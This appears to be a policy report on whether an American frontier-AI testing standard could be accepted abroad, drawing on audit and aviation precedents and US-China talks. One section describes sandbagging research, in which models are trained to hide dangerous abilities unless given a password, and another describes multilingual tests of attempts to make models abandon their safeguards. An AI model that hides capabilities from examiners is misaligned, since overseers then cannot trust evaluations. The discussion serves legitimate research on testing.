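Suppose a hospital group in Lyon buys an American model to summarise patient records. The model has passed the American test, and French officials have accepted the result. A month later someone finds a way around its safeguards, and the US government requires a licence for every foreign user. The hospitals lose access to the model, although it is no more dangerous to their patients than before.

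The certificate showed that the model had passed a safety test, but it didn't guarantee that the hospitals could keep using it. The same department that houses CAISI sent the June letter. Every government that accepted the certificate would make it easier for its hospitals and banks to buy American models, and those that bought them would have more to lose from the next letter.

Supporters of the American plans can reply that allies already depend on American companies. The strongest models are American, and testing a model thoroughly before release requires help from the company that made it. If France refused to recognise American tests, its hospitals would still want American models and would know less about them. Europe is building large computing centres to train its own models, but Al Majalla points out that these centres will probably still need Nvidia's chips.

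The reply is strong on models but weaker on testing. UK AISI can examine a frontier model as well as almost anyone, but in September it did not have the model. Governments can also rely on American tests without relying on American models. CAISI has tested several Chinese open-weight models and published the results. A hospital in Lyon could read CAISI's report on one of them, download the model and run it on its own servers, and Washington could not take back the report or the model. The hospital would have to add its own safeguards and accept a somewhat weaker model.

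American officials could reduce the worry without giving up much. They could promise allied hospitals and power companies a notice period before any cutoff, except in an emergency, and publish the grounds for a cutoff. Amodei's plan would partly address the worry, since it limits the grounds on which the government could reverse a release. The June order guarantees foreign users neither notice nor published grounds.

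### Joint tests by national institutes

Governments have already practised testing models together. In November 2024 ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the United Kingdom became the network's coordinator, and the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as CAISI had.

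In the first joint exercise, a pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it made things up when given a text to work from. The pilot was useful mainly because teams that thought they were running the same test learned which details of the setup they needed to agree on first.

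Singapore led the second exercise, which compared two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Malay, Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Korean. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to get the models to help with violent and non-violent crime, breach privacy, infringe copyright or abandon their safeguards. Another AI model and speakers of each language both graded the answers.

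Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the size of the gap depended on the language and the kind of harm. The AI grader was also less reliable in some languages than in others, so the institutes concluded that people still had to check its grading. An American body that tested refusals only in English could therefore pass a model whose safeguards were weaker in Malay.

The third exercise, in 2025, dealt with agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The institutes concentrated on testing methods, because an agent's score can change with the number of attempts it gets, the tools it has or the model's settings. Two countries could give an agent the same hacking task and disagree about whether the agent was dangerous only because one allowed it more attempts.

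That effect can be large. If an agent has a 10% chance of completing an attack on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 65% for ten tries. A common standard would have to fix the number of tries, or at least require every tester to report it.

These exercises are the best evidence so far that states can agree on how to test a model. The participants produced common methods despite having different languages and legal systems. But the stakes were low, because the first two exercises used models anyone could download, none of the exercises set a pass mark, and no company lost a sale over the results. Agreement will be harder when one country's test can keep another country's product off the market.

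The United States helped run the first exercise but did not take part in the next two. It still tests jointly with other countries, as the assessment of Kimi K3 shows, but it now does the most sensitive work with Britain alone. Other members would notice if Washington presented an American test as the natural starting point for everyone. China is not a member of the network, so even full agreement among its members would leave out the other country with frontier labs.

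### What Washington and Beijing offer everyone else

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a coalition for securing the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. By February its signatories included Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, Britain, Singapore, Israel, Greece, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to The Straits Times' *American diplomats to ramp up efforts to help sell AI in Asia*. Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands followed in June, bringing its supporters to more than 20 countries, according to IANS' *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

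The coalition helps its members buy American technology. A "concierge" service advises them through some of America's roughly 270 diplomatic posts, and the State Department has offered up to $200 million to put cheap smartphones with American or allied software on sale in the Indo-Pacific. AI SPARK, a Pax Silica programme that started in July 2026, gives money and technical help to Southeast Asian governments that want to use American AI in public services. The smartphone money depends on Congress, however, and Bureaucracy Times, a little-known American site, questions in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) how Washington would finance a further $250 million fund proposed in December.

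The White House wants to export "full-stack" AI packages to allies, with standards included alongside hardware, models and software, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept. Advances ‘Full-Stack’ AI Exports With $200M Indo-Pacific Fund*. A country could therefore acquire American tests together with the chips.

Yet Pax Silica's message is hard to reconcile with compulsory testing. At the June summit Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a declaration on AI that favoured growth and investment, and said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (quoted in Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026)). If Washington later asked the same governments to keep untested models off their markets, they could cite Helberg in objecting.

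WAICO offers training, introductions to suppliers and a seat on its Council. China also promotes cheap open-weight models, which a government can run on its own machines. That appeals to countries that, according to The Next Web (2026), were not consulted about the G7's idea of trusted partners.

| What a government may want | Pax Silica and AI SPARK | WAICO | Hassabis's testing standard |
|---|---|---|---|
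| Access to AI | Help buying American chips and models | Help finding suppliers and sharing open-source software | No access, but better information about a purchase |
| Money | Some grants, partly subject to Congress | Training and shared technology | None |
| A say in the rules | A place in a coalition whose obligations are still under discussion | A seat on the Council | No stated role for foreign governments |
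| Tests in its own languages | Not part of the announced offer | Not part of the announced offer | Possible, but not in the essay |

Neither the United States nor China yet requires other countries to use only its AI technology. CNA's *US-China AI race* cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who points out that countries already run Chinese models on Nvidia chips and often want to mix the two countries' technology. He expects difficulty if Washington or Beijing makes countries give up one side's technology to get the other's. An American testing standard could unintentionally have that effect if adopting it meant banning models that hadn't passed, because a country would then lose any Chinese model whose maker had refused the test.

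### How the choice looks from India, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia

The four governments have chosen differently, and their motives mostly have to be inferred from their interests. India joined Pax Silica, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* lists India's engineering talent and growing capacity to process minerals among members' contributions. But India has also backed a central role for the UN in AI decisions, along with China and the other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. It has its own AI safety institute, and its constitution officially recognises 22 languages. A standard that let Indian examiners write the Hindi and Tamil parts would suit India much better than a finished American one.

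Brazil helped found WAICO, according to dwealth.news' *Has AI Changed the Global Order?*, but that is a weak source for such an important claim. There is better evidence that Brazil wants a say in the rules. Its Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024, and when Brazil chaired the BRICS group of large emerging economies in July 2025, the members' leaders called for AI governance centred on the UN. Brazilian regulators might use an American hacking test as evidence under Brazilian law, but they would find it harder to explain to their Congress why an American body's pass mark should bind them.

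Indonesia is a member of WAICO, and its most immediate need is inexpensive AI that works in Indonesian. If its health ministry wanted a chatbot to advise village clinics, it could use an American test to check whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. That information is as useful in Jakarta as in Washington. But the ministry would need a second test to check whether the model gives the right dose of a medicine in Javanese, and it would probably care more about that one.

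Malaysia belongs to WAICO too, but it hosts large data centres that depend on American chips, so it has more to lose than Indonesia from a quarrel with Washington. If the Commerce Department made adopting American tests a condition of chip exports, Malaysia might well agree, at least for models that run in those data centres. But it would be adopting the tests under pressure, and officials would have reason to drop them once Chinese chips were good enough to replace American ones.

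Singapore comes closest to belonging to both camps. It has joined Pax Silica, and in September it was considering an invitation to WAICO. It also led two strands of the network's joint tests, including the one that found weaker safeguards in languages other than English. If Singapore ran American hacking tests alongside its own tests in Malay and Tamil and published the combined results, its neighbours could use them without relying on Washington alone.

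## What have earlier American-led approval regimes achieved abroad?

The AI testing standard that India, Brazil and the other governments would be judging has no record yet, but American regulators have one in company audits and aircraft. In both fields, most other countries accepted American checks for years without a vote on the rules. China resisted the audit inspections for more than a decade before giving in. It had long relied on American aviation approvals, but in 2019 it grounded an American aircraft model while the American regulator was still calling it safe.

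### When one market's rules spread by themselves

Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, explained how the European Union gets companies around the world to follow its rules without asking other governments. A company that must meet European rules to sell in Europe often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two systems. Columbia Law School's summary of her article, also titled *The Brussels Effect*, contrasts this with rules that cross borders because governments agree on them or because one government threatens others with sanctions.

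Bradford's mechanism needs five conditions. The market must be large, and its government must be able to regulate it and must choose to write strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, and making a different product for each market must cost too much. She developed these conditions to explain Europe's influence, but they also help us judge whether an American AI test would spread without foreign governments' agreement.

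The relevant measure of market size is how much a company would lose by leaving. The United States is a huge market for AI, but Chinese labs don't yet earn much there. Even on the most generous assumption, MiniMax makes about $25 million a year in gross profit from American customers.

The government's capacity to regulate is split between two offices. CAISI has capable examiners but can't punish anyone. The Commerce Department can, as it showed in June, but has no published standard to enforce. Congress would have to give one body both the examiners and the power to punish.

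Strictness matters because a company that sells in many countries can satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest rule, so a lenient rule changes nothing abroad. The American framework is voluntary and leaves out open-weight models, while Europe's AI Act is binding. Under current law, a lab that wanted one set of rules worldwide would have more reason to follow Europe's. A compulsory American test could change that for hacking and biology, but labs would still have to meet Europe's rules on manipulation.

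Bradford expects rules on consumer markets to spread better than rules on capital, because investors can take their money elsewhere while consumers mostly stay where they are. Hassabis's plan fits this condition well because it would regulate deployment in the American market wherever the model was trained, so a lab couldn't escape the rule by moving. But when an American downloads a model from a Chinese site, there is no seller the rule can reach.

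The cost of making separate products is harder to judge, because some parts of an AI product are easier to vary by country than others. A lab can add a filter for American users or delay its American launch quite cheaply, but keeping a second version of the model, trained to be worse at hacking, means maintaining two products. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models before release, so the change affected users everywhere. Bloomberg linked their decision to China's proposed export controls. Those controls may therefore be the best example so far of one government's rules changing frontier models worldwide.

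These conditions conflict for an American test. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards for American users alone, so the test may change nothing elsewhere. An open-weight model is released worldwide as the same file, so a change made to pass the test would reach everyone. But labs that give their weights away earn little in America and can most easily ignore the rule.

Market pressure could still lead a lab such as Mistral to adopt the American standard, if its models reached the frontier and it had large American sales. Bradford also describes how companies that already follow a foreign rule later press their own government to adopt it, so that domestic competitors face the same costs. A European lab could lobby Brussels this way without much embarrassment, but a Chinese lab that asked Beijing to copy an American test would be taking a political risk.

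### Agreeing on the need for a standard, but not on whose

Governments that want a common standard can still fail to get one because they prefer different versions of it. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Krasner argued that states mostly disagreed about which of several workable arrangements to choose for broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite observation of the earth. He described these as disputes over points on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no state can do better without another doing worse. Better information doesn't settle such disputes, which differ from the more familiar problem of mistrust or poor information leaving everyone worse off than necessary. Krasner explained the outcomes by the states' interests and relative power.

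A hacking test for AI models could easily produce such a dispute. The American and Chinese governments both fear AI attacks on their networks and might gain from a shared test, but each would prefer one it had helped write.

In a small game that illustrates the problem, each government chooses either the US standard or one written by an international body. If they choose differently, each uses its chosen standard alone. The payoffs are invented, and the American payoff comes first in each pair.

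| | China chooses the US standard | China chooses the international standard |
|---|---|---|
| **US chooses the US standard** | (4, 2) | (1, 1) |
| **US chooses the international standard** | (1, 1) | (2, 4) |

If China and the United States both use the US standard, China's payoff is 2 and the United States' is 4. China would prefer the international standard, but either country's payoff would fall to 1 if it switched alone. If both use the international standard, the United States gets 2 and China gets 4, and again either would fall to 1 by leaving. Both common standards are therefore stable, and the payoffs don't determine which one the two governments will reach.

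The government that moves first has an advantage in this game. If Washington adopts its own standard and clearly won't change it, China gets a payoff of 2 for following and 1 for not following, so it follows. Given these payoffs, Hassabis's hope that American tests will become the "starting point" for international ones makes sense.

Now suppose China gets 3 instead of 1 from standing apart. It would then leave the US standard, which gives it only 2. Both countries would stay in the international standard, because China gets 4 from staying and the United States still gets 2 from staying and 1 from leaving. Moving first no longer helps the United States, since China won't follow.

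That result depends on the United States preferring joining an international standard to standing alone. The Trump administration's vote against the UN's scientific panel raises some doubt that it does. If each government valued standing apart at 3, neither common standard would last.

China could well benefit greatly from staying out of an American-led testing standard. Its labs have a large home market, can win users abroad by giving models away, and wouldn't have to show unreleased work to a rival. A serious accident with an AI model might make staying out less attractive, because Beijing would value a common test more. Washington could also try to make it less attractive, as Congress did in the dispute over audits.

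### How American inspectors got to see Chinese audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges. Congress created it in 2002 after an accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Like FINRA, it is a private body that the SEC supervises. But it also inspects firms abroad, so it is the closer precedent for the international part of Hassabis's plan. An American who buys shares in a Chinese company relies on an auditor in Shanghai or Hong Kong, and the PCAOB wants to check that auditor's work.

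The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, works in more than 50 jurisdictions. Only mainland China and Hong Kong refused its inspections, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*. Chinese law required companies to keep records of their business in China inside the country, and The Accountant reports that laws on state secrets and national security also limited foreign access to auditors' working papers. The two sides made some arrangements in the 2010s, but these didn't give inspectors full access. Chinese companies could still sell shares in New York during this time, so refusing had few consequences for Beijing.

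Congress increased the penalties for blocking inspections with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on 18 December 2020, according to the Federal Register. Under the act, the PCAOB decides whether a foreign government is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. If so, the SEC identifies the listed companies that use those firms, and the companies must make extra disclosures. If a company is identified three years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in its shares.

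The PCAOB made its first finding against China and Hong Kong in 2021, so the ban could have begun in 2024. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said roughly 200 companies were at risk (Cooley PubCo, 2022).

China began to give way well before the deadline. In March 2022 the PCAOB opened investigations into two mainland accounting firms and one in Hong Kong, and the following month China's securities regulator started helping it to get documents. Orrick (2022), a law firm, also dates the softening in China's position to April. On 26 August the securities regulator and the finance ministry signed an agreement with the PCAOB. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) of that date gives three main terms:

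- The board alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities.
- Inspectors see complete working papers, with nothing removed, and can keep the information they need.
- They can interview and take testimony from anyone who worked on the audits.

The full text of the agreement was not public, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*, so outsiders had to rely on each side's summary. Gensler said the results would show whether the agreement worked.

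The PCAOB tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November to inspect KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. The inspectors chose eight audits, including audits of large state-owned enterprises and other kinds of company that Beijing had considered too sensitive. They asked for documents in two batches to see whether Chinese officials would meet both deadlines. The officials did, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) of 15 December, and they also arranged the testimony that the board wanted. That day, almost two years after the delisting act became law, the board concluded that it had full access and withdrew its finding against China.

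The PCAOB published the first inspection reports on 10 May 2023 (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Chair Williams Praises HFCAA Upon Issuance of Inspection Reports*, 2023). It found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers. In each case the auditor had not collected enough evidence to support its work on the company's accounts or financial controls. The board called these rates unacceptable but said first inspections in other countries had produced similar findings.

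Seven of the eight audits inspected were bad, but this did not bring back the trading ban, because the act penalises a government for refusing inspections, not for poor results. China could therefore open the files without putting the listings at risk. A lab that submitted a model to the Standards Body would not have that protection, because Hassabis's proposal would eventually bar models that fail from the American market. A rule that penalised only a refusal to be tested would be easier for China to accept, but it would let dangerous models through.

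Inspections had consequences for some auditors. The PCAOB later barred the Hong Kong firm Centurion ZD permanently and imposed a $75,000 fine over its work for the coffee chain Luckin and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax.

### How secure is the access now?

In December 2022 Congress shortened the time before a trading ban from three years to two, so a ban would come sooner if China started refusing inspections again. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*, its running list of findings, shows none in effect.

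American officials still have doubts. In February, Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026) reported that SEC chair Paul Atkins wanted new board members to look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China in October, watching inspections in Shanghai and meeting the chairman of the securities regulator and a vice minister of finance in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the Americans insisted that they were not lowering their standards and that cooperation still depended on full access.

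The agreement has therefore lasted more than four years, despite poor relations between the two countries. It worked mainly because the threat was credible. Congress had written the penalty and the timetable into law, so Chinese officials could work out when the ban would begin and knew what would prevent it. No such threat exists yet for frontier AI. Hassabis gives no date for the compulsory stage of his proposal, and the White House has exempted the open-weight models that Chinese labs are best known for.

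The threat also carried weight because American exchanges gave Chinese companies access to a large pool of investors, whom a company already listed there couldn't quickly replace. But this advantage has shrunk. Mondaq's *When Listing Is Not An Option*, a legal commentary, describes pressure from both governments on new Chinese listings, with Chinese regulators giving their last approvals in the first half of 2025. The Chinese AI labs Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong. Advanced Nvidia chips are probably harder for a Chinese AI lab to replace than American customers or investors.

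Trust in the tester mattered much less, because Beijing only had to allow the PCAOB's inspections. It didn't have to use the findings or believe that the inspectors were fair. The audit case is therefore good evidence that a threat can make a state submit to inspection, but little evidence of whether China would accept an American test result for its own purposes.

Chinese companies also have new reasons to question what they gain by complying with American rules. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) reports that on 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop AI models, to its list of Chinese military companies. Five weeks later two Republican lawmakers asked the SEC to restrict such companies' access to American investors, and suggested a warning flag on their ticker symbols as one way to do it, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026). These measures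 are unrelated to audits, so good audit papers wouldn't protect a company from them. A Chinese lab would have the same worry about passing an American safety test.

An agreement can also depend on the agency that signed it. When Republicans in Congress planned to close the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, the PCAOB's then chair, Erica Williams, warned that its agreements with foreign governments had no provision for a transfer and would need renegotiating, which could take years, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Chair ‘Deeply Troubled’ By GOP’s Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator*. Williams was defending her own agency, but a testing agreement between Beijing and CAISI could have the same problem if Congress later moved CAISI's work to a Standards Body.

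### The 737 MAX and trust in the American regulator

The aviation regulator in a manufacturer's home country certifies its aircraft designs, and regulators elsewhere normally check that approval without repeating every test. Boeing aircraft get their original approval from the FAA, the agency on which Amodei bases his plan. By early 2019, Chinese airlines were flying 96 Boeing 737 MAX 8s under this system.

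On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX 8 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another 737 MAX 8 had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier. On 11 March China grounded all its 737 MAX 8s, and Indonesia said it would do the same (Fortune, *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8*, 2019). China was the first country to act, within about 20 hours of the Ethiopian crash (Zhou Xin and Zhenhua Lu, *China's 'zero tolerance' attitude means grounding troubled Boeing 737 Max 8*, South China Morning Post).

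The FAA repeated that it saw no safety problem with the Boeing 737 Max, even after the European Union and others had banned the aircraft (Fortune, 2019). President Trump grounded it in the United States on 13 March, two days after China's order to ground it (Reints, 2019, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*).

The Chinese regulator suspended use of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 before it had found the fault in the aircraft. It said it acted because two newly delivered aircraft of this type had crashed during take-off, and that it would contact Boeing and the FAA before telling airlines when they could fly again, according to Oman Observer's *China orders airlines to suspend use of Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft*. China could therefore withdraw its acceptance of the American approval in a day, but it still needed American information to decide what to do next. The FAA cleared a modified version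 of the aircraft in November 2020, and the Chinese regulator did the same in December 2021.

Much of the damage to the FAA's reputation came from how it had approved the 737 MAX. It had delegated a good deal of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and the US Department of Transportation began investigating the approval process. Delegation was reasonable because Boeing had more engineers who understood the aircraft than the FAA did. Hassabis has a similar reason for letting the labs help write the first AI tests. But a foreign government that remembers the 737 MAX may want the body's own examiners to take over fairly soon.

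The FAA also had a record of decades of safe flights when the crashes happened, which gave other countries a reason to trust it again. The Standards Body would start with no such record. If someone attacked a hospital network with the help of a model the body had passed a month earlier, foreign governments might have little reason to wait for the body's explanation.

Losing some trust in the FAA hasn't stopped China from buying American aircraft. In May 2026 it committed to buying 200 from Boeing, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s China Visit Will Likely Extend Trade Truce*. The purchase was partly political, since it was part of a trade deal, but China also has few alternatives. ChinaTravelNews reports yearly production of 448 for the 737 MAX, 654 for Airbus's competing A320neo family and 18 for China's own C919, so an airline that needs a hundred new aircraft has to buy most of them from Boeing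 or Airbus. American AI models are easier to replace, because a Chinese company can download a Chinese one the same day.

### Why China wants a European certificate for the C919

The C919 is a single-aisle passenger jet made by COMAC, a Chinese state-owned company. China's regulator certified it in September 2022, and it has more than 300 firm orders from the country's three largest state-owned airlines. It has been much harder to sell abroad. According to Air Data News, foreign carriers have been put off because the jet lacks a certificate that major Western regulators recognise.

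China has aviation safety agreements with both the United States and the European Union, but these haven't made Western approval automatic. According to Fortune (2024), COMAC's ARJ21, a smaller jet than its C919, entered commercial service in 2016 but eight years later still had no FAA certificate and only one customer outside China, an Indonesian airline. COMAC has largely avoided asking the FAA to certify the C919 and has concentrated on the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Air Data News links this to poor relations between Washington and Beijing.

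EASA's review of the C919 shows that China will allow extensive foreign testing when it wants the result. EASA technicians and pilots are in Shanghai almost permanently for ground evaluations and test flights, and by spring 2026 they had reached the third of four phases, Air Data News reports. China's regulator has asked airlines to help. But the work is slow: in 2025 EASA's executive director, Florian Guillermet, said that certification could take another three to six years (Jennings and Xu, in *China's C919 stuck on tarmac in Europe as certification timeline extended*). By then COMAC and EASA had worked together for four years, according to Avioradar.

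COMAC is seeking EASA's approval partly to sell planes outside Europe. No European airline had asked EASA to hurry as of early 2024, but Guillermet said that a certificate would help COMAC expand in Africa and Asia, where many countries base their own procedures on European ones. In the lab's decision rule, this is the extra profit that approval brings in other countries, which can evidently be large enough to make a Chinese state company accept years of foreign examination.

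The C919 therefore suggests that a respected certificate can attract Chinese companies without a threat. It offers less support for an American-led standard, because COMAC chose the European regulator. A Chinese AI lab that wanted to reassure a bank in Jakarta might likewise prefer a certificate from a European or Singaporean institute, as long as the bank trusted it.

AI certificates also lack the demand that makes aircraft certificates valuable. An airline can't legally fly passengers in an aircraft that its regulator hasn't approved, and the regulators in many smaller countries rely on EASA or the FAA. Companies in those countries can use Kimi or Qwen without anybody's approval. An AI certificate would become much more valuable if banks, insurers or health ministries refused to use models without one, and they could do that without waiting for a treaty.

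### Where frontier AI differs from audits and aircraft

An audit file can contain sensitive information, such as details of a state oil company's customers or a defence supplier's contracts, but nobody can use the file itself to break into a power station. An unreleased model with its safeguards removed might be able to do that, so a lab that handed one to American examiners could be giving a rival government a weapon. EASA's pilots can fly the C919 without gaining the ability to build one, whereas anyone with a copy of a model's weights has the whole product.

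The American government also has much less control over how a model reaches its users. A stock exchange can stop trading in a company's shares, and an airport can refuse to let an aircraft land, but a downloaded model doesn't depend on access to an exchange or an airport.

Closed models resemble the earlier cases more closely, because the government can order an American host to stop serving one, much as the SEC can order a halt to trading in a company's shares. A threat modelled on the delisting act would therefore be stronger if Chinese labs moved their best models to paid access.

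Speed would still be a problem. The audit law took about two years to get inspectors full access, and the C919 has been waiting for its European certificate since 2022. At its recent pace of six main versions in 11 months, Zhipu would release about 13 in two years. Accounting firms audit their clients every year using much the same methods, and an airliner's design can stay in service for decades, so an agreement in either field is still useful if it comes late. An AI testing agreement that took as long would have to cover access and procedure, because any models or test questions the negotiators started with would be out of date.

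## What kind of standard might both rivals accept?

The United States and China have had a formal dialogue on AI since September 2026, which gives them a place to negotiate a testing standard. So far they have talked mostly about how to warn each other when something goes wrong. Agreeing on a shared standard would be much harder, because each government would have to trust the results of tests run on models it can't have a copy of, using questions it may not be allowed to read.

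### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

The US-China AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, set it up. They held its first session during consultations on 20 to 23 September, according to a statement by China's Commerce Ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Before the Trump-Xi summit in Washington, the two sides also discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), a Hungarian report.

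The presidents endorsed both ideas at the summit. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, another exchange in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced the same three things but called the first a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's new term. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

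The governments differed more over how much the dialogue should do. A Chinese spokesman said two days later that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, with the American talks alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump thought the United States was at least a year ahead and was wary of sharing anything, telling reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up" (quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

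The incident channel still lacks its main rules. By 17 November neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Suppose an American lab's agents escape from a test and break into a university's computers in Wuhan. A quick warning would help the university, but it would also reveal to Beijing what the lab's unreleased model can do. Officials would need to agree in advance how serious an incident must be before they report it, which would require some of the same definitions as a testing standard.

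Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that he had earlier mentioned runaway agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities as possible topics.

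Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes" but gave no details (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

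The presidents' conversation may have been the exchange that both governments had promised for November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or any result on testing. The American agenda included swapping test methods, but the Chinese statements about the dialogue don't mention testing. There is no public sign that either side ever had a common testing standard on its agenda.

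### Why a convincing test is hard to share

A sceptic is most likely to believe a test after reading the questions, rerunning them and getting the same score. For dangerous capabilities, though, the developer wants a low score, and it can train the model to fail published tasks while keeping the underlying skill. If a hacking test uses a particular flaw in a web server, the developer can train the model not to exploit that flaw without reducing the rest of its hacking ability.

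Keeping test questions secret gives only limited protection against cheating, because a lab could train a model to hide dangerous knowledge without seeing any of the questions. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide such knowledge unless the user gave a password. Without the password, the models also did badly on a test of hazardous knowledge that wasn't part of their training.

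In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found that examiners can often recover a hidden ability by training the model a little further on good examples. But this training requires the model's weights or something close to them. The best check for this kind of cheating therefore needs the access that a rival is least willing to give.

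The questions can also be dangerous. A good biology test shows which steps of a procedure most amateurs get wrong, and its answer key explains how to do them correctly. A hacking test may contain a working attack. An examiner has reason to keep this material from other governments even when nobody is trying to cheat.

Some of the test can still be checked later. Before a test, the examiners can publish a *hash* of the questions, a short string of characters calculated from the text. Changing one letter gives a completely different hash. When the examiners retire the questions a year later and publish them, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody altered the test after seeing the scores. A lab can do the same with its weights, to show that the model it released is the one the examiners tested. The method doesn't work for biology questions that are too dangerous ever to publish.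 Each side might let a few of the other's experts read those in a guarded room.

### Who holds the model during the test?

Neither government is likely to hand an unreleased model to the other's security agencies. Letting examiners query the model on the lab's own servers protects the weights, but the lab can read the test questions and could switch to a weaker model during the test.

In principle, a sealed computer can protect both the lab's model and the examiners' questions. The lab loads an encrypted model and the examiners load encrypted questions. The chip decrypts them inside a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read, runs the test, and releases only the score. It also produces a signed record of which program it ran, so both sides can check that the computer didn't copy anything out.

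This requires a lot of trust in the chip. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a team led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing under $1,000 to steal secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which whoever houses it would have. The two governments could keep the computer in a third country, such as Singapore, and have both sides guard it. But the best chips are American, and in July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in one of its products. Nvidia denied that the backdoors existed.

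### Do trade rules reach AI models?

A compulsory American test would be a trade barrier, and China could challenge it under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lets governments regulate products for reasons such as safety or national security, but they mustn't restrict trade more than necessary or treat foreign products worse than domestic ones. They should base their regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

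That agreement covers goods but not services. A robot with a model inside is a good, but paid access to a model over the internet is probably a service. WTO members have never settled whether a downloaded file is a good or a service. The rules on standards therefore probably don't cover most of the frontier models that Hassabis wants to test.

A separate agreement on services has looser rules, and the strictest of them apply only to the kinds of service a country has promised to open. The United States made promises on computer services in the 1990s that might cover chatbots, though this is unclear. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest court, found that American promises on recreational services covered online gambling, which Washington said it had never intended.

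Both agreements also allow governments to make exceptions for essential security. Washington argues that each country alone may judge when it needs them. WTO panels rejected that argument in 2022, in cases about American steel tariffs. Washington appealed, but the Appellate Body had lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. Trade law is therefore unlikely to stop either government. It matters more to countries such as Japan or Brazil, which want to keep trading with both and would prefer a standard they could defend under trade rules.

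### An American body with foreign seats

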